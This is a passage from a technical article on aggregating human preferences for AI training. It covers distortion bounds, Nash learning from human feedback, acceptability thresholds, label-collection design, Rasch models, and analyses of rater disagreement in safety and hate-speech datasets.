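They also tested the theorem in a simulation with alternatives numbered from 0 to 1. Below 0.8, everyone's utility for an alternative equals its number. From 0.8 upwards, a hidden variable makes each alternative worth either twice its number or nothing, with equal probability. The mean utility still equals the number, so it rises steadily through 0.8, but the Borda count climbs to 0.9 just below 0.8 and falls to 0.45 just above it. Standard preference learning recovered utilities that closely followed the Borda count. Distributional preference learning,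 a method from the same paper that predicts a range of utilities, correctly showed a wide spread above 0.8.

Pooling made the model more cautious in this simulation than mean utility would be, but in the two-response example it favours a response that three people strongly reject, so it has no fixed bias towards or against severe content. Halpern and colleagues say Borda count favours broadly acceptable compromises and ranks polarising responses lower. In a summarisation example from Shirali and colleagues, one group strongly prefers long summaries, an equally large group strongly prefers short ones, and a third slightly prefers medium ones. Borda count ranks the medium summaries first, although their mean reward is the lowest. But a compromise can win only if it is among the responses people compare, so if developers never include C, the Borda winner is B.

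### How much average utility can be lost

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure how much average utility a training method can lose because it learns only from comparisons. They place each person's utilities between 0 and 1 and define the method's distortion as the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility the method achieves, for the worst possible population. A distortion of 1 means no loss, and a distortion of 2 means the method may achieve only half of the best achievable average.

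They assume that each person picks x over y with probability σ(k × (utility of x − utility of y)). The number k measures how decisively people choose. (Gölz and colleagues call it β, which here already stands for the weight on the reference model.) If each person contributes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion lower than

(k / 2) × (1 + e^(−k)) / (1 − e^(−k))

even with unlimited data. For large k, this is roughly k / 2.

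| k | Chance of picking a response of utility 0 over one of utility 1 | Lowest distortion any method can guarantee | Upper bound for standard training without a closeness limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 4.6 | 1% | 2.34 | 5.5 |
| 10 | 0.005% | 5.0 | 25 |

The bounds worsen with k because the logistic curve flattens at its ends. Gölz and colleagues construct a population in which a small minority has a utility of 1 for one special response and 0 for the rest. Everyone else has a utility of 0 for the special response and a tiny positive utility for the others. They size the groups so that choices between any two responses split evenly. The labels then don't reveal which response is special, although it has by far the highest average utility when k is large.

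When people's choices are fully deterministic, their comparisons reveal nothing about how strongly they feel, as Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) note in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*. People with sharp thresholds who choose with near certainty are close to this case whenever they compare a boundary pair.

#### Nash learning from human feedback

Nash learning from human feedback achieves the lowest distortion that any method can guarantee. As Zeng and colleagues describe, developers first train a model to predict how often people prefer one response to another, instead of compressing people's choices into one score per response. They then look for a Nash equilibrium, here a language model whose responses people prefer, on average, at least half the time against those of any rival model. In one text summarisation test, people were predicted to prefer summaries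 from a model trained this way over those from a model trained with a standard reward model 59.8% of the time. Training is harder, though, because the model has to improve against an opponent instead of maximising a fixed score.

In Gölz and colleagues' proof, the equilibrium model's advantage comes from a direct comparison with the model that has the highest average utility. The equilibrium model is preferred at least half the time, so the proof has to allow for the bend in the logistic curve only once. Borda count scores both models against all the other responses, which means allowing for the bend twice. The upper bound for standard training is therefore the square of the lowest possible distortion.

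Nash learning still overrides the minority in the running example. If one response beats every other by a majority, the method produces only that response unless a penalty keeps it close to the reference model. B beats A, C and D with at least 70% of the votes each time. Adding D no longer changes the winner, but three people reject B.

Such an outcome can also go unnoticed when distortion is low. Suppose a response has a utility of 1 for seven people and 0 for three. Its average utility is 0.7, and no response can average more than 1, so the best response's average is at most 1.43 times as high. A method that guarantees a distortion of at most 2.34 may therefore choose a response that is worthless to three people in ten.

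Brodkey and colleagues address this by extending the guarantee to groups that developers name in advance, and their method can give different groups different responses. In a test with people's ratings of four coffees, the average distortion for the worst-off group was 1.08, compared with 1.28 under Nash learning. This helps people with low thresholds only if the named groups separate them from everyone else. If group membership is unrelated to preferences, the worst-case guarantee is no better than before.

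### When pooling is harmless

Pooling loses little when people agree, or when they disagree in the small, unrelated ways that Siththaranjan and colleagues' theorem covers. It may also be reasonable when developers want one shared standard. Shirali and colleagues mention truth and safety as areas where a broadly accepted standard may matter more than individual preferences.

More recent work also makes standard training look less fragile. Gölz and colleagues had shown that its distortion can grow exponentially with k when the trained model must stay close to a reference model. In their example, one response dominates the comparisons, but the reference model almost never writes it. The other two responses are scored mostly on how they do against the dominant one, so the trained model can choose the wrong one of the two. In *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, Oko, Ulichney and colleagues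 trace the exponential loss to the mismatch between the responses being compared and those the reference model writes. If the compared responses come from the reference model itself, the distortion of standard training with capped rewards grows only in proportion to k, which is the best possible rate. The paper's summary describes the loss as relatively moderate unless the mismatch is extreme.

Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) offer another defense of pooling in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*. They prove that if each pair of responses has at most one label, a reward model gives the highest score to a response that beats every other, provided one exists. The same holds if developers replace several labels with the majority's choice. But with a single label per pair, one response "beats" another if the one person who answered preferred it. Majority labels guarantee B's victory in the running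 example and discard the soft label, the 70% share that at least showed that people disagreed. The paper also finds that standard training fails a criterion that requires fairness across groups.

### Mean utility as a target

Much of the case against pooling assumes that mean utility is the right goal, and Shirali and colleagues argue that it is. Adding 10 to all of one person's rewards leaves their choices unchanged but can change who counts as worst off, so a rule that maximises the worst-off person's reward depends on arbitrary numbers. The same addition doesn't change how options rank by mean reward. Shirali and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, only weighted sums of people's rewards avoid depending on such arbitrary numbers, and they see equal weights as the natural choice.

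Their argument leaves open how to compare one person's units with another's. In the Bradley-Terry model, someone who becomes ten times as decisive gets ten times the influence on the mean, even if they feel no more strongly than before. Siththaranjan and colleagues also warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. If one person in a million has an absolute priority that puts B's value at minus infinity, B's mean value is minus infinity too.

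Mean utility also doesn't depend on how benefits are distributed. Halpern and colleagues compare a response worth 2 to everyone with one worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the rest. The means are equal, but the product of people's utilities, known as Nash welfare, is higher for the first response. Another goal could be to satisfy as many people's thresholds as possible. In the running example, A and C are acceptable to all ten people and B to seven. Counting these people doesn't require weighing one person's disgust against another's enjoyment, but we can't tell from comparisons alone which responses anyone finds acceptable.

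Egalitarian goals such as Nash welfare also need more than the usual data. Halpern and colleagues explain that one comparison per person cannot distinguish a population in which everyone is indifferent from one split evenly between strong opposing preferences. Under certain assumptions about the structure of preferences, two comparisons per person are enough to identify the types of people and how common each type is, as long as developers record which answers came from the same person.

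## Collecting labels that show where a person's threshold lies

To find personal thresholds, developers have to decide what to ask people, about which responses and how often. Suppose one person judges the two responses from the running example, A (severity 0.3) and B (severity 0.7). Different questions reveal very different amounts about that person's threshold:

| Question | Example answer | What it shows about the threshold |
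|---|---|---|
| Which is better? | A | Nothing certain. The person may reject B, reject both, or just like milder writing |
| Which is better, or are both unacceptable? | Both unacceptable | It is below 0.3 |
| Is each response acceptable? | A is, B isn't | It is between 0.3 and 0.7 |
| How good is each, from 1 to 100? | A gets 70, B gets 20 | It may be between 0.3 and 0.7, but no score means "unacceptable" |
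| What should the model avoid? | Gratuitous gore | It exists, at an unknown severity |

A plain "tie" option adds little, because two responses can be equally good or equally bad. Developers sometimes collect finer answers and then discard them. *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2024) reports that the Llama 3 team recorded four grades of preference, from "marginally better" to "significantly better", but merged the top two for training and dropped the rest. In the paper's experiments, reward models trained on finer grades were more accurate, and including some ties helped.

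However, Liu and colleagues also suggest telling raters that "slightly better" means 75% of the population would prefer that response. A rater with a threshold of 0.5 who knew the crowd well would then call B slightly better because 70% of people prefer it, even though the rater personally found it unacceptable. Labels collected this way suit a model of the crowd but don't show the rater's own threshold.

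Acceptability labels can distinguish people who give the same ranking. In a dataset on Hugging Face, people rank four responses and mark any they find unacceptable. Fourteen people judged answers to a question about whether the world should stop eating beef, and four of them gave the same ranking. One of the four accepted every response, two rejected only the lowest-ranked one, and one rejected the lowest two. Acceptability labels can also be wrong. Another rater marked all four responses unacceptable but explained that "we all deserve good things", which doesn't seem to fit the label.

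Graded scales record how strongly people feel. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), people moved a slider between "Terrible" and "Perfect", and the software stored its position as a hidden score from 1 to 100. The researchers acknowledge that such scores are noisier than rankings and harder to compare between people. A 40 could mean "unacceptable" from one person and "dull but fine" from another. Developers could fix this by asking each person where on the slider "unacceptable" begins.

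People can also state their limits in words. PRISM participants wrote instructions for an AI system, including what they didn't want to see. They rated how important qualities such as creativity were to them, but these ratings correlated only weakly with their judgements of the same qualities in conversations. Kirk and colleagues think the design of the task may partly explain the weak correlation.

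*CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) had roughly 1,000 people in 19 countries rate criteria for responses on a scale from −10 to 10 and add their own. Scores based on the pooled criteria predicted which of two new responses a rater preferred a little over 60% of the time. Because the criteria were pooled, this result doesn't show how well a person's own criteria predict that person's choices. A condensed version with at most four criteria per prompt often reflects the dominant views among participants. Developers can learn from a rule such as "no gratuitous gore" which quality to ask a person about, but the person still has to judge actual responses to show what they count as gratuitous.

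### When several responses are acceptable

Forced choices also make acceptable responses look unacceptable. All ten people in the running example accept both A and C (severity 0.45), but they all prefer C, so A loses every comparison between the two.

*Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studied this loss with 20 people in Malaysia and 107 prompts on locally sensitive subjects. Three people judged each prompt's three responses and could accept any number of them. They accepted more than one response in 70% of cases and none in 1.9%. On 79% of prompts, at least two responses were each acceptable to a majority of the raters. Training on a single winner would discard all but one of these. The response shown third won on only 14 prompts, although a majority accepted it on 73.

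The 79% figure is less striking than it looks because raters accepted 65% of all responses. If each judgement were an independent draw with that probability, about 80% of prompts would meet the same criterion. When Chua and colleagues required all three raters to agree, the share fell to 21.5%. Forty-four prompts also had no unique winner, so the win counts depend partly on how the researchers broke ties.

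The individual examples are better evidence that the discarded responses had merit. On a prompt about showing solidarity with Gaza at work, all three raters accepted a response that gave pragmatic advice, and two also accepted one that weighed moral principle against career obligations. A forced choice would have recorded the second response only as the loser, the same as a response that everyone rejected.

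### How many labels a threshold takes

In most comparisons of randomly chosen responses, both responses fall on the same side of a person's threshold. If severities are spread evenly from 0 to 1, someone with threshold t finds a random response acceptable with probability t. The probability that two random responses form a boundary pair, with one on each side of the threshold, is therefore 2t(1 − t).

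| Threshold | Both acceptable | Boundary pair | Both unacceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| 0.9 | 81% | 18% | 1% |
| 0.98 | 96% | 4% | 0.04% |

Even a boundary pair locates the threshold only roughly, since its two severities are 0.5 apart on average.

The responses that language models produce by default may be less varied than this. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, sampled sets of four responses from each of 21 models. On average, only 15% of the sets contained a response expressing traditional values. When the researchers instead asked a model to write four responses at once that represented diverse values, the share rose to 60%. Default responses could also vary too little in severity, though the study didn't measure this. If none of the candidates is severe enough to cross a person's threshold, the labels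 can't show where it lies, so developers may have to write severe responses on purpose.

A severity ladder locates a person's threshold systematically. Suppose a ladder has 15 steps, with severities of 1/16, 2/16 and so on up to 15/16. The threshold can then lie in any of 16 places: below the first step, between two neighbouring steps, or above the last. Each error-free acceptability label can halve the remaining possibilities, so four labels are enough to find which place it is.

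Someone with a threshold of 0.9 would accept steps 8, 12 and 14, in that order, then reject step 15. These four labels place the threshold between 0.875 and 0.9375. Narrowing the range this much using responses of random severity would take about 31 acceptability labels on average.

This method, called bisection, is sensitive to mistakes. If the same person wrongly rejects step 8, the search ends just below 0.5, however carefully they answer afterwards. Developers can protect against errors by asking several times at each step and following the majority:

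| Answers at each step | Total labels | Threshold located correctly with 5% errors | With 10% errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 81% | 66% |
| 3 | up to 12 | 97% | 89% |
| 5 | up to 20 | 99.5% | 97% |

With three answers per step, developers can stop as soon as two agree, which lowers the average to between eight and nine labels. Information theory implies that any method that is right nearly every time needs an average of at least 5.6 labels if 5% of labels are wrong, and at least 7.5 if 10% are.

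These figures assume that errors are independent and equally likely at every step. A person who sees the same text three times may repeat their first answer, so developers should vary the wording while keeping the severity the same. Errors are also probably more common near the threshold.

Developers also need to check the ladder of responses. They can ask people how graphic each response is, separately from whether it is acceptable, to distinguish disagreements about severity from differences in thresholds.

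The number of labels grows quickly because thresholds differ between qualities and between kinds of request. Four qualities and five kinds of request require 20 ladders, which take 80 labels per person if the labels contain no errors and about 170 with the majority-of-three method.

### Why one anonymous comparison per person is too few

Many systems collect far fewer labels than this from each person. One dataset from LM Arena, a public site where people compare chatbots, had 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, or fewer than three each on average (Aiyer and Shao, 2026). In *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, Aiyer and Shao ask how many times each person must compare the same pair before developers can rank options by average utility.

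One comparison per person cannot separate the two populations from the discussion of pooling in which B wins 53.9% of the time. Asking everyone twice reveals a difference:

| Person's two choices | Three in ten value B at −0.1 | One in ten values B at −5 |
|---|---|---|
| B both times | 29.9% | 32.3% |
| One of each | 48.1% | 43.3% |
| A both times | 22.0% | 24.4% |

If developers lose track of who gave which answers, both populations again show 53.9% for B.

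More repetitions give a more detailed picture. If someone picks B with probability p, the Bradley-Terry formula implies that their reward gap in B's favour is ln(p / (1 − p)). This can be written as an infinite sum:

(p − (1 − p)) + (p² − (1 − p)²) / 2 + (p³ − (1 − p)³) / 3 + …

Here p² is the chance that the person picks B twice in a row, p³ is the chance that they pick it three times in a row, and so on. Developers can estimate these chances across the population without knowing anyone's p. With d comparisons per person, they can estimate the first d terms, and the error from leaving out the rest shrinks exponentially as d grows.

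The number of comparisons needed per person therefore rises only with the logarithm of 1/Δ, where Δ is the smallest difference in average utility that the ranking has to detect. Aiyer and Shao prove that no method can improve on this rate. One of their methods chooses the number of comparisons at random for each person and gives the later terms extra weight to compensate. In simulations, it averaged between 1 and 2.24 comparisons per person, although a few people had to answer more.

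The result assumes that people choose with Bradley-Terry randomness of a known size. People who choose almost deterministically are the hardest case. For example, if someone values A at 0.3 and B at −5, the true gap is 5.3, but the first ten terms add up to only 2.9 and the first hundred to 4.7.

Asking about different severities is better for locating a person's threshold, because repeating one pair doesn't locate it. Anonymous acceptability labels are enough if developers want one response that as many people as possible find acceptable, because finding it requires only the share of people who accept each candidate. To give each person a response within their own threshold, developers need to know who gave which label.

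### Public datasets that keep individual labels

Three public datasets record which person gave each label. In DICES, described by Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *DICES Dataset*, people judged the safety of conversations in which someone tried to provoke a chatbot into a bad answer. For PRISM, 1,500 people born in 75 countries talked with 21 language models and scored the responses. Zhang and colleagues collected Community Alignment from 3,603 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. (They also surveyed 15,000 people in the same countries, but that was a separate study.)

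| Dataset | Raters per item | Labels per person | Type of label |
|---|---|---|---|
| DICES, 350 conversations | 123, or 104 after quality checks | 350 conversations, 16 safety questions each | Yes, no or unsure |
| DICES, 990 conversations | 60–70 | About 417 conversations on average, 24 safety questions each | Yes, no or unsure |
| PRISM | 1 | Median of 19 comparisons | Hidden score from 1 to 100 |
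| Community Alignment | At least 10 on 2,582 prompts | Median of 67 comparisons | Best of four responses |

The smaller part of DICES comes closest to measuring thresholds. Every rater judged the same conversations, which experts sorted into four degrees of harm, so researchers can check whether a rater's "unsafe" answers begin at a particular degree. But the conversations differ in topic and wording as well as severity. The experts and the crowd also disagreed. Experts considered 30% of the conversations unsafe when most of the crowd considered them safe, and the reverse happened with 4%. A rater may also consider a conversation unsafe for the public without personally objecting to it, or personally object to one they consider safe for the public.

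PRISM usefully links each person's scores to rules in their own words. But people wrote their own prompts, so two people rarely judged the same response. A low score doesn't show that a response was unacceptable, and 19 comparisons are too few to cover many qualities.

Community Alignment has more labels per person and many prompts that several people answered. Its responses express different values, which makes it useful for studying differences in taste. But choosing the best of four responses doesn't show which of the other three the person would have accepted. People also explained 44% of their choices, and researchers could search these explanations for signs of outright rejection.

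### One standard or personal judgement

The instructions given to raters determine whose threshold the labels describe. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes prescriptive annotation, in which raters apply one standard from written guidelines, from descriptive annotation, in which they give their own judgement.

The researchers randomly divided 60 people into three groups, and each group labelled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. They measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when raters agree no more than they would by chance and 1 when they agree completely.

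| Instructions | Average agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?", with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| The same question, with only a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

The third group apparently fell back on personal judgement. Developers who ask about a standard without explaining it in detail may therefore get a mixture of personal opinions and mistake them for errors.

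Prescriptive annotation makes sense when a company has to apply one content policy to everyone. Disagreement then means that a rater has made a mistake or that the guidelines are unclear, and outsiders can read the guidelines and challenge them. But someone has to choose the standard, and they may ignore minority views. In *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (2026), for example, experts labelled responses "great", "acceptable" or "unacceptable" with a particular normative framework in mind. Such labels can show where the threshold lies under that framework, but they are not meant to measure the experts' personal thresholds.

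Descriptive annotation is well suited to finding personal thresholds because it treats differences between people as information. Its main weakness is that developers can't easily tell a sincere minority view from a mistake. Röttger and colleagues estimate that it also needs dozens or even hundreds of raters per item to represent a population.

The wording also has to be consistent. Chua and colleagues told participants to decide whether each response was "acceptable to you", but the rating instructions asked whether it was acceptable "in the Malaysian context". Someone who enjoys a crude joke but thinks it would offend most Malaysians could reasonably answer either way. A developer who wants a fixed limit for everyone and personal thresholds below it could ask two questions and store the answers separately.

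### The cost to raters

To find out what a person can't accept, developers usually have to show them some of it. The smaller part of DICES contains 350 conversations, and experts considered about 210 of them at least debatable in their degree of harm. At a median of two minutes each, rating all 350 would take nearly twelve hours. The burden is also uneven, since a joke about lynching may hurt a Black rater more than a White one.

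Aroyo and colleagues warned raters about offensive content and let them quit. Chua and colleagues let participants skip any prompt, or withdraw and still be paid for completed work.

The order of questions also affects how much distressing material people see. For someone with a threshold of 0.5, bisection on the 15-step ladder takes four labels but shows them three unacceptable responses, one at severity 0.75. Starting at the bottom and stopping at the first response they reject takes nine labels but shows them only one unacceptable response, just over their threshold. If all 16 positions of the threshold are equally likely, bisection shows people two unacceptable responses on average, while climbing shows them at most one but takes an average of about 8.4 labels. A compromise is to ask people to describe their limits first, then start well below those limits and climb in small steps.

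Letting people skip material protects them but can distort the data, because those with the lowest thresholds are the most likely to skip. In the running example, three of the ten people reject B. If two of them skip it and developers ignore the missing answers, the measured rejection rate falls from 30% to 12.5%. Developers should therefore record skips separately and let people say that they skipped a response because they didn't want to read it.

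## Testing whether disagreement reflects thresholds or noise

Imagine two groups of people who judge five versions of a story, each more severe than the last. In both groups, 90% accept level 1, 70% accept level 2, 50% accept level 3, 30% accept level 4 and 10% accept level 5. Everyone in the sharp group has a personal threshold and accepts exactly the versions below it. People in the random group have no thresholds and answer each question by chance, with a 90% probability of accepting level 1, 70% for level 2 and so on.

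Pooled labels look the same for both groups, however many people answer. Developers can tell the groups apart only if they know which answers came from the same person. In the sharp group, someone who rejects level 2 never accepts level 4. In the random group, 30% reject level 2 and, independently, 30% accept level 4, so 9% do both. We call it a reversal when someone rejects a milder response but accepts a more severe one.

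| Result | Sharp group | Random group |
|---|---|---|
| Rejects level 2 but accepts level 4 | 0% | 9% |
| Makes at least one reversal in five answers | 0% | 41% |
| Changes their answer when asked about level 3 twice | 0% | 50% |
| Judges all five levels three times, with identical answers and no reversals | 100% | 1.7% |

Five answers are weak evidence about one person, since 59% of the random group avoid reversals by luck. Five answers from each of several people are much stronger evidence about the group, because if ten people all answer at random, the chance that none of them makes a reversal is about 0.5%.

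### Slips, hesitation and steepness

Real people fit neither description exactly. Someone with a sharp threshold may misread a sentence or press the wrong button. If 5% of the sharp group's answers are slips, about 3% of people reject level 2 but accept level 4, and with 10% slips, about 6% do. A few such reversals don't rule out thresholds. A reversal may also mean the person disagrees about which version is more severe.

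Repeating items helps separate slips from hesitation. If slips are equally likely at every severity, a person who slips 5% of the time will change about 10% of their answers at every level. A hesitant person changes answers mostly near their own threshold. In the random group, everyone changes answers most often at level 3.

One formula can describe both kinds of inconsistency:

P(accept) = ε + (1 − 2ε) × σ(k × (t − s))

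Here s is the severity of the response, t is the person's threshold, ε is their rate of slips, and k is the steepness of their curve. Ignoring slips, acceptance falls from 90% to 10% over 4.4 / k levels. In the random group, k is about 1 per level, so the fall spans the whole ladder. With k at 10, it spans less than half a level. Without ε in the formula, one careless rejection of the mildest version would lower the fitted k and make a sharp threshold look gradual.

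Fitting this curve to each person separately can badly mislead. About 57% of the random group accept some levels, reject the others and make no reversals. Each of them has an infinite best-fitting steepness, for the same reason that unanimous comparisons have no best-fitting reward gap. Developers need repeated answers from each person, or a method that estimates steepness from many people's answers together.

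### Guttman scales and Rasch models

The sharp group's answers form a Guttman scale, which means that the number of versions a person accepts determines which ones they accept. Someone who accepts three of the five versions accepts the three mildest.

A Rasch model allows for some randomness. In its simplest form, the probability that a person accepts a response is σ(k × (t − s)), where σ is the logistic function, t is the person's threshold, s is the response's position on the same scale, and k is a steepness shared by everyone. As k grows, the randomness disappears and the model approaches a Guttman scale, in which each person accepts every response below their threshold and rejects every response above it.

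The Rasch model also gives a way to estimate k without knowing anyone's threshold. Take two responses with severities s₁ and s₂, where s₂ is higher, and consider only the people who accept exactly one of them. The odds that they accepted the milder one are

P(accept s₁, reject s₂) / P(reject s₁, accept s₂) = e^(k × (s₂ − s₁))

The odds that a person accepts level 2 and rejects level 4, rather than the reverse, are e^(2k) to 1, whatever their threshold t. In the random group, 49% accept level 2 and reject level 4, while 9% do the opposite. That gives odds of 5.4 to 1, so k is about 0.85 per level. If k were 3, the odds would be about 400 to 1. In the sharp group, they are infinite because nobody rejects level 2 and accepts level 4. The estimate of k assumes that everyone's curve is equally steep and that each person's answers are independent given their threshold.

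This is the Bradley-Terry formula again, with a reward of −k times the severity. People who accept exactly one of two responses have in effect compared them, and that comparison contains information about k but none about the threshold t. Estimating t requires the cases in which people accept both responses or reject both, which comparisons leave out.

### Rater thresholds for hate speech

Many rating tasks use several questions and more than two possible answers. The many-facet Rasch model handles these by adding a term for each part of the task:

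log(p_nijk / p_nij(k−1)) = θ_n − δ_i − α_j − τ_k

The left side is the log-odds that rater j gives comment n answer k on question i, rather than the next lower answer. (Here k numbers the answers and is not the steepness.) In a study of hate speech, θ_n is how hateful the comment is, and δ_i is how hateful a comment must be before raters agree with the question. The rater threshold α_j is higher for raters who need a comment to be more hateful before they report hatefulness. The last term, τ_k, is the extra step needed to move up to answer k.

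*Rating the Raters* (Sachdeva and Boudol, 2026) applied this model to the Measuring Hate Speech corpus, in which 11,143 people labelled 50,070 social media comments. The labels came from ten questions, ranging from whether a comment is disrespectful to whether it calls for mass killing. Sachdeva and Boudol first fitted the scale to people's answers. They then asked nine language models the same questions about 70 comments, each with more than 200 human annotations, and placed the models on the human scale.

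All nine had lower threshold parameters than the median person, so they reported hatefulness more readily. The last column below shows the effect when a rater with a parameter of zero would be equally likely to give either of two neighbouring answers.

| Language model | Rater threshold parameter | Chance of the more hateful answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −0.18 | 54% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −0.49 | 62% |
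| GPT-OSS 120B | −0.76 | 68% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −1.27 | 78% |

Across a larger set of 33 models, more capable ones tended to have higher parameters (correlation 0.52). Replacing human raters with a language model may therefore move the boundary, by an amount that depends on the model.

A single parameter per rater also hides variation within each rater. The models were more likely to call a comment hate speech than their overall parameters predicted, but generally less likely to say that it dehumanised people or called for violence or genocide. About 88% of both people and models agreed that one comment about violence against disabled people was violent, but 75% of people also called it genocidal, compared with 11% of the models. Reversing the order of the questions raised most models' parameters, and the parameters also shifted with the group a comment was about.

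The study found that agreement between raters can also be misleading. The models' ratings of calls for violence agreed well, but they didn't move up the five-point scale in a consistent order.

These results show where raters' thresholds lie but not how sharp they are. The equation gives every rater the same steepness, so an erratic rater and a precise one can have the same α. As Sachdeva and Boudol explain, researchers in the Rasch tradition treat a poor fit as information about the raters or the questions, not as a reason to change the model. A rater with far more or far fewer reversals than the model predicts would stand out as a poor fit.

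### The line between offensive and hateful

*Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026) looked for thresholds in HateXplain, a dataset of 20,148 posts. Three crowdworkers labelled each post as hate speech, offensive or normal, and highlighted the words that justified their choice. The raters disagreed on 950 posts in the test set, and on 405 of these (42.6%) they were divided only between "hate speech" and "offensive".

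If disagreements were spread evenly over the three pairs of labels, each pair would account for about a third, so 42.6% is a moderate excess. The paper supports its claim of concentration with a chi-square test, but that test compares how often raters disagreed about posts in each category. They disagreed about 67.9% of offensive posts, 50.5% of hateful ones and 35.5% of normal ones. Random errors could produce a similar pattern, because "offensive" is the middle category and a rater can mistakenly choose the label on either side of it.

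The words that raters highlighted are more informative. Muhumuza and colleagues measured overlap as the number of words both raters highlighted divided by the number that either highlighted. Among pairs who gave boundary posts different labels, 58.2% had an overlap above 0.5, and some highlighted exactly the same words. The average overlap was 0.586 for pairs who chose different labels and 0.568 for pairs who chose the same one, a difference that could easily be chance.

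This makes careless reading an unlikely explanation for most of these disagreements, but it doesn't show that the raters had stable thresholds. Two people who noticed the same slur and then more or less guessed between "hate speech" and "offensive" would also highlight the same word. Ruling out guessing would require the same people to judge the posts again, or to judge other posts of known severity.

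The researchers then trained three classifiers based on BERT, an older language model. The hard-label model learned the majority's choice. The soft-label model learned the share of raters who chose each label, such as two thirds hateful and one third offensive. The per-annotator model had a separate output layer, or head, for each of the 106 raters with at least 50 training posts.

| | Hard labels | Soft labels | Per-annotator heads |
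|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when raters agreed | 80.1% | 80.2% | 82.6% |
| Accuracy when raters disagreed | 57.9% | 57.7% | 54.5% |
| Gap in percentage points | 22.2 | 22.5 | 28.1 |
| Accuracy on hate/offensive boundary posts | 59.5% | 60.5% | 55.3% |
| Average confidence when wrong on these posts | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.50 |

Muhumuza and colleagues conclude that better training methods cannot recover what the majority vote discards, and that developers have to fix the problem when they collect the labels. The gap in accuracy is weak evidence for this, because a large gap may be unavoidable. Suppose 60% of all possible raters would call a post hateful and 40% would call it offensive. If three of them split two to one, the chance that the majority chose "hateful" is exactly 60%. A model given the true share would still match the majority label only 60% of the time on such posts, about what these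 models achieved.

The per-annotator result also provides little evidence about models with personal thresholds. To make a prediction, the researchers averaged the outputs of all 106 heads, which pools the raters again. They acknowledge that this can hide minority views even if individual heads have learned them. A better test would compare each head's predictions with new labels from the same rater.

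The confidence figures are the most useful result for developers. When the hard-label model was wrong about a boundary post, its average confidence was still 71%, because training on the majority's choice had led it to make confident predictions even where people disagreed.

### Consistent people who look unreliable

Raters can each be entirely consistent and still have a low agreement score. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) had three psychiatrists rate 360 chatbot responses about mental health on eight five-point scales, after a 90-minute session to align their standards. Their agreement, measured by the intraclass correlation, ranged from 0.087 to 0.295. This measure is 1 when differences between responses account for all the variation in ratings, and values below 0.40 count as poor.

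The lowest figure was for how clearly a response stated the chatbot's limits. One psychiatrist gave 332 of the 360 responses a 2, and explained in an interview that a high grade required an explicit reminder that the user was talking to an AI and not a professional. Another expert was satisfied if a response didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. Of the 170 responses that this second expert gave a 4, the first gave 163 a 2.

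A strict rule explains this pattern much better than noise does, but the rule concerns whether a reminder is present, not where a response falls on a severity scale. The same ratings could come from someone who pressed 2 out of habit. It would help to know whether the other 28 responses were the ones that contained a reminder. Asking the expert to rate the same responses again would not show whether the ratings came from a rule or a habit, because a careless habit can be as repeatable as a principle.

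*Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters* (Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues, 2025) introduces two measures of how well raters' scores respond to severity. Unlike a Rasch model, these measures don't assume that everyone perceives severity on the same underlying scale. They need only a reference that labels items safe or unsafe, which trained raters or the rest of the crowd can provide.

Weighted recall area captures broad distinctions. It is the sum, over all scores s, of

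P(score = s | unsafe) × P(score < s | safe)

One measure is the chance that a random unsafe item gets a higher score than a random safe one. Monotonic precision area captures finer distinctions. It uses the share of items at each score that are unsafe according to the reference. This share should rise with each step up the scale, and the measure penalises any step where it doesn't.

Neither measure tests for sharp thresholds. Suppose a rater gives 0 to every item labeled safe in the reference and 4 to every item labeled unsafe. Their weighted recall area is perfect, but their monotonic precision area is at most two thirds of the maximum because they never use the middle of the scale. Now suppose severities are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the reference threshold is 0.5, and a rater's threshold is 0.8. This rater scores only 40% of the unsafe items above the safe ones, so their weighted recall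 area is 0.4, even though they apply their own threshold without error.

The choice of reference also changed the results for real people. In a dataset of AI-generated images, groups of Black raters had the lowest values on both measures when the rest of the crowd supplied the reference. When trained raters supplied it, Latinx and East Asian groups had the lowest monotonic precision area. Removing "unresponsive" raters may remove a minority with a different boundary. Mishra and colleagues warn against using the measures to exclude groups and recommend examining the items behind a low value.

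### Vague tasks and differences in style

People also disagree for reasons other than thresholds or carelessness. *Diverging Preferences* (2025) sorts the causes of disagreement in preference datasets into ten categories under four headings: underspecified tasks, response style, refusals and annotation errors. Most disagreements came from causes such as underspecified tasks and differences in style.

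If a user asks for "a scary story", one rater may imagine a child reading it and another an adult, so they may choose different responses even if they have the same threshold for each audience. Stating the audience should remove this disagreement but leave any difference in thresholds. When the more graphic response is also longer, raters may be disagreeing about style or length. A severity ladder, a series of responses that differ only in how graphic they are, avoids this. Disagreements about refusals are more likely than the other kinds to involve thresholds, though a rater may prefer a refusal because the other answer was bad, not because the subject was unacceptable.

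### Doubts about whether people's lines are sharp

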